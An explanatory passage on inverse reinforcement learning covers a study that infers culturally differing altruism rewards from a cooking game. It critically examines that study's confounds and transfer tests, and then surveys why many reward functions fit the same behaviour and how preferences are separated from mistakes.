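They first rescaled the rewards to a common range. Suppose a reward function gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 to the three steps of a sharing run, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to the three steps of a cooking run. The averages are 0.4 and 0.5, and their ratio is 0.8.

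The four ratios were in the expected order. The fully altruistic program had the highest, followed by the Latino-trained, White-trained and non-altruistic programs. The highest ratio is below 1 and the lowest is above 0 because both kinds of run collect reward from shared features, such as holding an onion.

An observer can't predict how often a player shares from the sharing ratio alone, and also needs to know how noisy the player's choices are. In the example above, cooking is the better choice, so a player who always took the better choice would never share. The ratios do show that the loop picked up the difference between the two sets of traces, as it should have.

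Both groups' reward functions gave a high reward for onions in the pot. The Latino group's function gave a higher reward than the White group's for an onion lying on the bridge and for the other chef holding an onion. With the reward for onions in the player's own pot set to 1, the reward for the other chef holding an onion was 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group.

The scale puts the non-altruistic program at 0 and the fully altruistic one at 1, so 0.27 and 0.08 only place each group somewhere between those programs. A score of 0.08 doesn't necessarily mean that the group "cares slightly about the other chef". In the first section, a player who passed an onion one time in five got a negative number for passing it. Here the group that shared less gets a small positive number, because the two calculations put zero in different places and allow for different amounts of noise.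 The order of 0.27 and 0.08 is therefore safer to rely on than either number by itself, particularly as Oliveira and colleagues give no range of uncertainty for them.

### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues next applied the reward functions from the original kitchen, without further training, to six new layouts. They designed these by changing the counters, the onion store and the player's starting position, much as in the example with the relocated pot. Helping takes fewer steps than cooking in three of the layouts, more in two, and about the same number in one.

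The Latino-trained program had the higher sharing ratio in all six layouts. Both programs also had fairly high ratios in the three layouts where helping was quick. So the inferred rewards still distinguish the groups when the layout changes, and the programs' sharing varies sensibly with how long helping takes.

This is weaker evidence of transfer than the maze experiment by Fu and colleagues, who knew the true reward and could measure how much of it the retrained policy collected. Nobody knows the true reward of 300 people. The natural substitute would be to have people play the new layouts and compare their behavior with the policy's, but the participants played only the original kitchen. A policy trained on a reward function that values the other chef's onion more will tend to have a higher sharing ratio wherever onions can change hands, whether or not real players would do the same.

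Oliveira and colleagues concede that an imitator could have reproduced each group's average behaviour just as well in the original kitchen, but argue that only the reward carries over to new kitchens. They don't report how an imitator trained on the same traces performed in the six layouts, so the size of the learned reward's advantage is unknown.

### From onions to money

The last test used a task outside the cooking game, called "Keep or Donate". A program starts with 5 units of money and another agent starts with 2. At every step, each pays 1 unit in expenses, or occasionally 2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the program receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the other agent receives only 2. An episode lasts 100 steps, and at each step the program either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

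Onions don't appear in this task, so Oliveira and colleagues translated two of the kitchen features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They kept the reward values from the kitchen:

| Program | Other agent has the resource | I have the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 |
| White-trained | 0.08 | 1 |
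| Latino-trained | 0.27 | 1 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 |

They also added a penalty of 1 whenever the program's own balance fell to zero. Each program then learned a policy from scratch over 100,000 practice episodes using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error.

The Latino-trained program donated more often than the White-trained one. Donations were also more common when the program had plenty and the other agent had run out. The results held when the researchers doubled the episode length and when they made the larger expense more or less likely.

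A rough calculation shows why the programs behave like this. Expenses average 1.2 units a step, or nearly 10 between paydays, so the other agent's 2 units are soon gone. A donated unit typically gives that agent about one more step with money, which is worth 0.27 to the Latino-trained program and 0.08 to the White-trained one. If the donor later runs out a step early because it gave the unit away, it loses the reward of 1 for having money and may also incur the penalty of 1, for a total loss of up to 2. Donating is therefore worthwhile when the chance of needing the unit is below about 0.27/2, or 14%, for the Latino-trained program and 0.08/2, or 4%, for the White-trained one. Right after a large salary, the chance is low enough for both to donate, but later on the White-trained program stops first.

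The calculation also shows that the outcome had little room to vary. The two programs differ only in the reward for the other agent's money, and the program with the larger reward could hardly have donated less than the other. The task demonstrates that an inferred reward can produce sensible behaviour in an unfamiliar setting, which a program that merely copied the onion runs could not do, but it doesn't test whether people who share onions also share money.

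Much of the generalising happened before any program ran, in the translation that Oliveira and colleagues made by hand. They acknowledge this and note that hand-made features can introduce bias. Their choice of counterparts is also open to question. The kitchen had a feature for the player holding an onion, which looks like the natural counterpart to the feature for the other chef holding one. They instead used onions in the pot, which are already on their way to earning points. A different pairing could have changed the ratio between the two rewards, and therefore the amount donated.

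Oliveira and colleagues recommend checking the programs' choices by having Latino and White participants play the donation task themselves. If the choices did not match, the programs would be "culturally misaligned". To show why this might happen, they cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the framing of one game can change how people give, a measure of altruism inferred from a cooking game may not predict what they do with money.

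### What else could produce the gap

The two groups differed in more than ethnicity:

| | Latino (110) | White (190) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 51.8% | 77.9% |
| Mean age | 30.1 | 30.8 |
| Politically left | 54.6% | 42.6% |
| Politically centre | 20.9% | 41.1% |
| Politically right | 24.5% | 16.3% |

The sex ratio matters because men shared more. In an appendix, Oliveira and colleagues report that men were about 10% more altruistic than women in round 1, after controlling for age and politics, and that this difference was twice the size of the one between the cultural groups. They also confirm that Latino participants as a group still shared significantly more.

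It isn't clear what the 10% is a percentage of, but we can estimate a range for its effect. The share of men was 26 percentage points higher in the Latino group. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, the extra men would account for about 0.03 of the 0.10 raw gap between the groups. If men shared 0.20 more, the extra men would account for about half the gap.

Statistical controls can remove this effect from a comparison of averages. Oliveira and colleagues describe no such correction in the reward inference, which learned each group's function from all of that group's traces. Any effect of the extra men is therefore included in the 0.27, and it carried over to the donation task as part of a cultural value.

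Participants' politics are less of a concern for the reward functions. Left-leaning participants shared more than centrists in round 3, but only if the bot had helped them in round 2, and the inference used no data from round 3. Oliveira and colleagues also caution that this comparison needs more participants, about 205 in each political group.

The flat fee raises a different problem, because players who shared an onion gave up only points, which were worth nothing outside the game. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have accentuated the difference between the groups, and that paying players for each soup could change it. The fee also affects what the inferred numbers mean, because each group's reward for onions in its own pot is set to 1. Suppose both groups cared equally about the other chef, but Latino players cared only 30% as much about their own soup as the other group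 did. The other chef's onion would then be worth 0.08 to the other group and 0.08/0.3, or 0.27, to Latino players. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened. But indifference to the score can produce the same ratio as a desire to help, and paying for each soup would help to distinguish them.

The researchers also didn't ask participants what they believed about the other chef or what they intended by passing an onion. A participant who suspected the other chef was a bot might have thought there was no one to help.

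These gaps bear on whether "altruism" is the right word for what the programs learned. The 2023 preprint of *Culturally-Attuned AI*, titled *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, proposed that a program should acquire a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The published version uses the more restrained phrase "culturally-typical behaviors and values". A trade-press article from PYMNTS, *New Research Shows AI Agents Learn Altruism From Human Behavior*, adds that the learned rewards describe patterns in behaviour rather than judgments about what people ought to do. The method would pick up a group's prejudices as readily as its generosity, a risk that Oliveira and colleagues raise. They suggest filtering both the program's training data and its actions.

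Meltzoff calls the work an initial "proof of concept", according to Joseph. In a University of Washington release, senior author Rajesh Rao says he expects the approach to scale with more, and more varied, data from each culture, so that a company could adapt a model to a culture before deploying it there. More data would reduce the error in the averages, but it would not correct for an unbalanced sample or supply a missing feature. No one seems to have independently replicated the published study so far, and it covers two groups and one kind of helping.

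### One reward for a whole group

Each reward function was fitted to the pooled traces of everyone in a group, so it describes an average. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes estimating individual members' value systems from aggregating them into one for the whole society, and offers a method that handles distinct groups. Oliveira and colleagues estimated the aggregate directly and defined the groups in advance from what participants wrote on a form.

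The researchers had little choice but to pool the players' data, because about ten onion runs per person are too few to infer one player's reward with any confidence. Pooling also gives more weight to fast players, who carry more onions in a minute, and makes the result unsuitable for predicting individuals, a use the researchers don't recommend. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026), a statement from Barragan's employer, stresses that the aim is to recognise context rather than to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes.

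An average can also mislead about the group itself once the game changes. In the single-onion example from the first section, the formula predicted that a player who shared 20% of the time would share 29% once the designer halved the worth of a cooked onion. Now suppose that the 20% comes from a group in which one player in five always shares and the rest never do. Pooling their moves gives the same 20%, and so the same prediction of 29%. But if both kinds of player have strong preferences, halving the worth of a cooked onion changes nobody's mind, and the group goes on sharing 20% of the time.

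## Why many reward functions fit the same play

With enough rounds from each player, an observer would not need to pool different people into one average, but still could not determine what any one player wants. Many different reward functions would fit a player's choices perfectly even if the observer could watch that player forever, the player chose exactly as the noisy-rationality formula describes, and the observer knew β, the discount factor and the rules of the game.

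A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. Rawat and Rust count identifiability among the basic problems that economics and machine learning share, and researchers in both fields have worked out quite precisely which reward functions fit the same record of play. Every example below sets β to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

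### A reward that fits any play

Anyone can write down one fitting reward function without solving the game. It is the one that the discriminator in adversarial IRL ends up learning:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s)

For the player who shares one onion in five, this gives ln 0.2 = −1.609 for sharing and ln 0.8 = −0.223 for cooking. The noisy-rationality formula takes the exponential of each number, which gives back 0.2 and 0.8. These already add up to 1, so the fit is perfect. The same method would also perfectly fit someone pressing keys at random.

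The log-policy reward also fits play in games with many steps, as van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) prove in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Under this reward, the soft value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of its action probabilities, which is ln 1, or 0. Every future state is then worth 0, so the player appears to choose by immediate reward alone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted player. Play in a single game can't rule out this assumption, because the log-policy reward makes any player look short-sighted.

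The first section gave the same onion player a different reward, 1 for cooking and −0.386 for sharing, with the same gap of 1.386 between the two actions. When the designer halved the worth of a cooked onion, that reward predicted that sharing would rise to 29%. Under the log-policy reward, halving the value for cooking raises it from −0.223 to −0.112, so cooking seems more attractive and the predicted rate of sharing falls to 18%. That prediction is worse than an imitator's, which would stay at 20%.

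Halving a reward only makes sense if the observer knows where zero is, and the player's choices reveal only differences between rewards. If the designer had instead cut the reward for cooking by 0.5 in the player's own units, the observer could have subtracted 0.5 from it in either version and got 29% both times.

### Rewards paid in advance

An observer can't tell from a single decision how high the rewards are overall. In a game with several steps, even more reward functions fit the same play, because moving reward from one step to another can also leave the player's choices unchanged.

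Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states where the game has ended. Then define a new reward:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here E[h(s′)] is the expected value of h in the next state. The new reward pays the player in advance for heading to a state and takes the payment back when the player acts there. Over a whole game, the extra terms add up to

γh(s₁) − h(s₀) + γ × (γh(s₂) − h(s₁)) + γ² × (γh(s₃) − h(s₂)) + …

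Each payment cancels against the next deduction, and only −h(s₀) is left. That amount depends on where the game started, and nothing the player does can change it. The same cancellation works from any later state, so the value of every action available in s falls by the same amount:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − h(s)

The noisy-rationality formula depends only on differences between actions in the same state, so adding γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward leaves the policy unchanged. This is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. Ng and colleagues introduced it in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, while studying which changes to a reward preserve the best policy. They also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to do so unless one knows more about the game. The adversarial method of Fu and colleagues includes the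 same two terms because they were trying to remove shaping from the reward.

The log-policy reward is the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the player's own value function. With β = 1, ln π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), and expanding Q gives r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The two-step kitchen from the second section shows what can go wrong. A player at the pot either cooks the onion or walks to the counter, where they pass it or leave it. The first column of the table below gives the reward inferred in that example. Shaping this reward with a potential of 1 at the counter and no discounting adds 1 to the reward for walking there and subtracts 1 from the rewards for passing the onion and leaving it.

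| | Original reward | Shaped reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2.40 | 2.40 | −0.60 |
| Walking to the counter | 0 | 1 | −0.80 |
| Passing the onion | 2.08 | 1.08 | −0.12 |
| Leaving the onion | 0 | −1 | −2.20 |
| Predicted walks, counter open | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Predicted walks, counter closed | 8% | 20% | 45% |

The two columns describe players who behave identically in the original game. The first likes giving onions away, while the second likes it only half as much but also enjoys the walk and hates abandoning an onion.

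In the last row, the designer has closed the counter, so walking there now ends the round with nothing gained. Someone who walked only to give would nearly always stay at the pot. Under the shaped reward, the player still collects the advance payment of 1 but never reaches the point where the game takes it back, so the predicted rate of walking is more than twice as high. Under the log-policy reward, players are predicted to walk to the closed counter as often as they did when it was open.

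### How much play leaves open

Cao and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the state and the action, the rewards that fit a given policy are exactly those produced by potential shaping of the log-policy reward with some h. Because h can take any value in each state, one number per state is left free. For example, a game with 10 states and 4 actions has 40 unknown rewards. The policy supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. That gives 30 equations for 40 unknowns, leaving 10 free.

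Ambiguity also arises when a reward depends on how an action turns out. Suppose a player puts an onion on the counter, and the partner picks it up half the time. One player values this at 2 if the partner takes the onion and 0 otherwise. Another values it at 1 either way, perhaps because offering feels good. Both expect an average reward of 1 from offering, so if cooking is also worth 1, both players offer half their onions. If a more attentive partner takes 90% of the onions, the first player's average rises to 1.8 and they offer 69% of their onions, while the second player still offers 50%. Play with a single partner whose habits don't change can't reveal this difference, which is roughly the difference between wanting someone to have something and wanting to be a giver.

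Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this second ambiguity S′-redistribution, since it redistributes reward among the possible next states s′. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that two reward functions produce the same noisily rational policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution or a combination of the two. This holds whether players allow for their own future noise or plan as if they will make every later choice perfectly. Skalse and colleagues (2022) add that recorded trajectories place no constraint on the rewards for anything players can't reach.

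A player who never errs reveals much less about the reward than one who sometimes does. If cooking is worth 1 and the player always cooks, sharing could be worth 0.9 or −50, and only occasional slips would show how large the gap is. A perfect player's policy determines only which actions are best in each state, and Skalse and Abate show that in all but the very smallest games this isn't enough to rank the remaining policies. A constant reward also fits, since it makes all play optimal.

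Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, narrow this larger set of rewards by adding more players, none of whom needs to be perfect. The observer has to know in advance how badly each player might be playing, and can then rule out any reward under which that player would have done worse. This method never rules out the constant reward, however many players are added.

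The ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only to train a program to play the same game. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the player is noisily rational, every reward that fits the play ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. This guarantee fails when the transition rules or the discount factor change, with minor exceptions such as games where actions don't affect what happens next. However small the change, some rewards that fit the old play will be as far from the true reward in the new game as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows.

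The onion on the counter shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect. A third player might value the offer at 1,001 if the partner takes the onion and −999 otherwise. The offer is still worth 1 on average when the partner takes half the onions. If the partner starts taking 51%, the average rises to 21, and the player gives away nearly every onion.

Nobody has such preferences, and the theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that inferred rewards usually fail in new games. But it does mean that any success depends partly on whatever led the researchers to discard rewards like this one, which the play did not rule out.

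### What narrows the set, and at what price

One remedy is to assume the reward for one action in each state. This fixes the one free number per state, and van der Laan and colleagues prove that only one reward function then fits the play. Assuming the average reward across each state's actions also works.

The two-step kitchen already relied on such an assumption at each of its two states. Leaving the onion was worth 0, and so was walking. Suppose walking is instead worth −0.5 to the player. The same play then implies that soup is worth 1.90 instead of 2.40, while passing stays at 2.08. The player now seems to prefer passing an onion to making soup, although only the assumption about walking has changed. The order reverses whenever walking is worth less than −0.32.

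Economists often set such an unknown to zero because they have no data on it. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows the consequences for a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. An analyst who sets the firm's fixed running costs to zero will overestimate its profits. The analyst must then also overestimate the cost of entry to explain why the firm doesn't enter more readily, and the scrap value it gets on exit to explain why it ever leaves. The model fits the firm's behaviour perfectly. But when a subsidy covers a percentage of the inflated entry cost, the model predicts that the firm will enter and leave repeatedly to profit from the subsidy. Setting the scrap value to zero instead can make the predicted effect go in the wrong direction.

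Restricting the list of features can have the same effect as assuming some of the rewards. If the only features are "soup" and "partner gets an onion", the reward cannot express a liking for the walk, which rules out most potentials. In two simple cases from Skalse and Abate, rewards that depend only on the state and the action rule out S′-redistribution, and rewards that attach to a single transition rule out potential shaping. The true reward must still be expressible with the listed features. If players do enjoy the walk, the procedure will still return two weights, and those weights may even fit the play.

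Watching the same player under two sets of rules requires fewer assumptions about the reward. Each set of rules has its own family of rewards that fit the play, and the true reward must belong to both families. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two sets of transition rules differ enough, the families share at most one reward function, up to a constant added everywhere. Whether they differ enough depends on a system of linear equations, with one equation for each combination of state and action and two unknowns for each state, so the rules must make the player's actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

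Closing the counter is an experiment of this type. If players then walk 8% of the time, that rules out the shaped reward in the table, which predicted 20%. But the penalty for walking remains unknown. Players start at the pot and never return to it, so adding the same amount to the rewards for both actions there doesn't change their choices in either version of the game. Finding the penalty would require another rule change, such as one that sends players back to the pot.

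This approach assumes that the player wants the same things in both games. The theorem offers a partial check, because if the preferences changed, there may be no reward that fits both records. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, when the two sets of rules are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

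Observing players with different planning horizons can serve the same purpose as observing play under different rules. Someone who cares only about the present would treat the open counter as if it were closed, because whatever happens there comes too late to matter. Comparing this player with a patient one separates the reward for walking from the value of arriving. Cao and colleagues' theorem also covers this case, as long as the two discount factors make the problems different enough. But the observer has to know both discount factors and be sure that the two people want the same things, which are strong assumptions about players who differ in how far they look ahead.

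A clock allows something similar with one player. With one move left, players choose by the immediate reward and the value of the final position. With two moves left, they also consider the next choice, and so on. In a game without chance events, suppose a player can stay put at the start and reach every state within d moves. Cao and colleagues show that rounds of d + 1 moves are then enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the value of the final position is known.

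Many games have a clock, so this is an appealing source of information. But the observer needs many rounds to estimate a separate policy for each number of moves remaining, and the method fails if what players want changes as time runs out. Oliveira and colleagues could not have used it in the cooking-game study because they left the time remaining out of their features.

### Predictions that survive

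An observer can predict how players will respond to a change without knowing the true reward if every reward that fits the old play leads to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out when this happens, and the kitchen example illustrates the main cases. The table gives the predicted share of players at the pot who walk to the counter, first under the original reward and then under the log-policy reward.

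| Change to the game | Original reward | Log-policy reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 45% |
| Soup is worth 1 unit less | 69% | 69% |
| Players may no longer leave the onion | 42% | 42% |
| Soup is worth half as much | 73% | 38% |
| The counter is closed | 8% | 45% |

Adding or subtracting a known amount is safe because it shifts the values in the same way whichever reward one starts from. Removing an action is also safe if the remaining actions still lead where they did before, and so is multiplying every reward by the same factor. Halving only one reward is unsafe, for the same reason as in the single-onion example. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that adding known amounts and multiplying by a common factor are the only changes to rewards that are safe under all transition rules, apart from a uniform shift that has no effect. Changes to the transition rules themselves are generally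 unsafe.

The distinction matters in practice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of American farmland in which owners decide whether to plant crops. The original model assumed that some costs of switching between land uses were zero. Land-price data led them to reject that assumption, so they estimated a second model without it. Both models predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the researchers raised the cost of replanting, as a fertiliser tax might, the models predicted responses in opposite directions.

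By this standard, the six new layouts in the cooking-game study are the same kind of case as the closed counter, because moving the onions or the counters changes where each action leads. Predictions for those layouts depended on the limits that Oliveira and colleagues placed on the reward, such as making it a function of 18 numbers describing the state, and play in the original kitchen can't show whether those limits were right.

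Gameplay also determines some facts about the player's preferences, even though many reward functions fit it. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition rules and discount factor stay the same. Shaping changes the value of both policies by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the difference.

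In the kitchen, always cooking is worth 0.32 more than always walking over to pass the onion under all three rewards. The two policies are worth 2.40 and 2.08 under the original reward, −0.60 and −0.92 under the log-policy reward, and 1.90 and 1.58 under the reward with a walking penalty of 0.5. So the observer can conclude that this player is better off cooking than making the trip to share, but can't tell whether that is because the player prefers soup or dislikes walking.

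When a prediction isn't safe, an analyst may still be able to limit its range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, provide methods for calculating the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and the analyst's assumptions. Suppose the designer adds a hatch beside the pot that lets players pass an onion without walking. If walking carries no penalty, 29% of players at the pot will use the hatch. If the penalty is 0.5, 40% will. An observer who is confident that the penalty lies between those values can predict that 29% to 40% will use the hatch, which may be precise enough to decide whether it is worth building.

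All of these results treat the other player as part of the environment, so even when the change in the value of soup is known, a prediction is safe only if the partner plays as before. If the partner responds to the new scoring, the transition rule changes along with the reward.

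## Telling preferences from mistakes and limited planning

To infer a player's preferences from their moves, an observer has to know how good the player is at getting what they want. The examples in the previous section set β to 1, but observers of real players don't know β, and their conclusions depend on it.

Consider again the player who can cook an onion, worth 1, or pass it, worth w, and who passes it one time in five. The record fixes only the product β(1 − w), at 1.386, so each assumed β gives a different w:

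| Assumed β | Inferred worth of passing (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.77 |
| 1 | −0.386 |
| 1.386 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.72 |

The same player seems to dislike helping if β = 1 and to like it if β = 2. A careful player (β = 2) who still gives away a fifth of their onions must find sharing nearly as good as cooking. A careless player (β = 1) with no interest in helping would give away more than a fifth by accident, so giving away only that much suggests a dislike of helping. More rounds of the same choice would never show which description is right.

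The observer could try to estimate β from a different decision. Suppose the kitchen has two pots, one worth one point per onion and the other half a point, and the player picks the better pot 73% of the time. The odds are 2.7 to 1, so β × 0.5 = 1 and β = 2, which makes the player a willing helper. But this works only if the player wants points and chooses as carefully when sharing as when picking a pot. A skilled player who ignores the score will still look careless when choosing between pots.

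### Any reward fits any player

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could conclude without assuming anything about the player's skill. They define a planner as whatever turns a player's reward function into a policy, including skill, habits and biases, so p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy. A planner–reward pair is compatible with the play if applying the planner to the reward produces the player's policy. For the onion player, β = 1 with w = −0.386 is one compatible pair, and β = 2 with w = 0.307 is another.

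Their argument assumes the best case for the observer, who knows the player's policy and the rules of the game perfectly and so could learn nothing more by watching. To keep the notation simple, it also assumes that the player always takes the same action in a given state.

They first prove that any reward function fits any policy under some planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the given policy. Play alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. The previous section narrowed the possible rewards by watching the same player under different rules, but that relied on knowing the planner. An unknown planner could ignore the reward in every game.

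This matters to anyone acting on the player's behalf. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the player's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take a bound on regret from a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals. Under this bound, whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

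Suppose an assistant can either cook or share a single onion, and each option is worth between −1 and 1. An assistant that always cooks could lose as much as 2 compared with the better choice, and so could one that always shares. Choosing by coin toss loses at most 1 on average, half the worst possible loss, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

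A planner that ignores rewards is a poor theory of a person, and one might expect a preference for simple theories to eliminate it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. They then construct three absurd pairs that fit any player:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the player |
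|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and acts by rote |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the player does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what they do and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the player does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always errs |

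Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy is 10,000 characters long. One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns any compatible pair into that policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 characters. Each of the three absurd pairs consists of the policy plus a few extra characters, so it is about as short as a compatible pair can be.

Armstrong and Mindermann also prove this step, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Some such condition is necessary because a contrived language could give the true pair a one-character name. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language "reasonable".

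Under the same condition, they prove that simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Suppose a sensible explanation of a player's moves is that the player likes soup and is fairly good at making it. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it is given produces the same moves. The new explanation is that the player hates soup but keeps making it because of bad planning, and its description is only a couple of minus signs longer.

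The remaining step, that a sensible pair is *more* complex than the absurd ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with three arguments. First, a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind when the questions come in a different order. Third, thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple formula for separating what people want from how they err.

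These arguments are plausible but not conclusive. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a reward function is usually a much more compact description of a task than a policy. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might therefore already contain something like goals and a way of pursuing them. A sensible pair of these could then be about as short as the absurd pairs, but simplicity alone would not pick it out, because it would still be tied with them and with its own opposite.

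### What people assume about one another

People often agree about which of someone's actions were mistakes. When a character in a platform game runs off a cliff, spectators say that the player slipped, not that the player wanted to fall. If behaviour can't distinguish preferences from mistakes, we need to explain why spectators agree.

Armstrong and Mindermann raise this objection themselves. They reply that people must share assumptions about which wishes are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that people can't have learned them from observation alone. An algorithm could use the same assumptions, and they hope that a small set would be enough for it to learn the rest from data.

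Agreement is strongest in cases like the cliff, where hardly anyone would want the outcome. It helps less in the cooking game, where spectators could reasonably disagree about whether a player who never passes an onion is selfish or just hasn't noticed the bridge. Shared assumptions can also lead a whole community to misjudge the same kind of player.

Some evidence suggests that an observer can learn a lot about people's preferences with only modest assumptions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who make one-off choices between two options under uncertainty, where the unknown preference is how they trade off two kinds of mistake. It derives conditions under which an observer can identify that trade-off exactly, even if the person isn't an optimal decision-maker. The trade-off is easier to identify when the choices involve more uncertainty.

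Uncertainty helps reveal a player's preferences. Suppose a player has to guess whether their partner needs an onion. When the answer is obvious, all players act alike, so their actions don't show how they weigh an unnecessary onion against a missed request. Borderline cases are more informative. If a player starts passing the onion once the chance of need exceeds 25%, they are indifferent at 25%, where the onion is three times as likely to be unneeded as needed. An unnecessary onion must therefore bother them a third as much as a missed request. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, because the example already makes a substantial assumption by reducing the player's preferences to a single trade-off.

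### How wrong the assumed planner can be

Reward inference has to assume something about the planner, and no simple assumption is exactly true of people, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the three standard planners. They assume unlimited data and ask whether the inferred reward would still identify the best policies or, as a stricter test, rank all policies correctly.

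| Planner the observer assumes | Best policies still correct for | Full ranking still correct for |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes a best action | No one who departs from the assumption | No one, except in the smallest games |
| Noisy rationality, planning as if later choices will be perfect | Anyone who takes the best action most often and every action sometimes | Noisily rational players with any β |
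| Maximum entropy, which allows for later noise | No simple description | Maximum-entropy players with any β |

Assuming noisy rationality therefore works fairly well for inferring what is best for the player, but less well for inferring how much they value the alternatives. Suppose cooking an onion is worth 1, passing it 0.9 and dropping it 0. The player chooses to cook four times in five and otherwise presses a random key, which sometimes cooks too. Overall, they cook 86.7% of the time, pass 6.7% and drop 6.7%. An observer who assumes noisy rationality correctly infers that cooking is best, but wrongly infers that the player values passing an onion no more than dropping it.

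By these standards a wrong β is harmless. In the example that opened this section, cooking ranks above sharing under both values of β. The two values give different answers about whether sharing is better than getting nothing, because the player never had the option of getting nothing. In the two-step kitchen, the player could leave the onion on the counter, which provided that comparison. Changing β from 1 to 2 there halves the weights on soup (from 2.40 to 1.20) and passing (from 2.08 to 1.04), so passing is still worth 87% of a soup.

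Errors about the discount factor or the transition rules are more serious. In their longer study, Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in either can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. In their 2023 paper, they had presumed that nearly correct values would give a nearly correct ranking, but left the analysis for later. The problem arises because potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel exactly only at the right discount factor. If those terms are very large, even a slight mismatch leaves a large remainder.

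They also prove that a small error in the estimated policy can have a large effect. If an observer estimates that a player cooks 49% of the time when the true rate is 51%, the observer will infer a slight preference for sharing when the player slightly prefers cooking. Their proof depends on players who are almost indifferent between everything, and they suggest that an observer could reasonably exclude such players. These theorems are about the worst case, and don't show how large the errors are for typical players.

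### Building a bias into the planner, or learning it

The most direct response is to find out how people err and build those errors into the planner. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this by using Bayesian inference to identify preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more gradually after that, so people can change their minds as a temptation gets closer.

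Suppose a player at the onion crate can take a direct lane to the pot and have soup in 5 steps. A longer lane passes the pot after 6 steps and reaches the partner after 10. In every round, the player starts down the longer lane, stops at the pot to cook, and has soup at step 7.

No value of helping explains this detour if the player has an ordinary discount factor and is rewarded only for soup and helping. If helping was worth taking the long lane at the start, it is even more attractive at the pot, when most of the walk is done. An observer who assumes noisy rationality has to treat the detour as a mistake that recurs every round. Errors like this distort the inferred reward because they repeat instead of averaging out.

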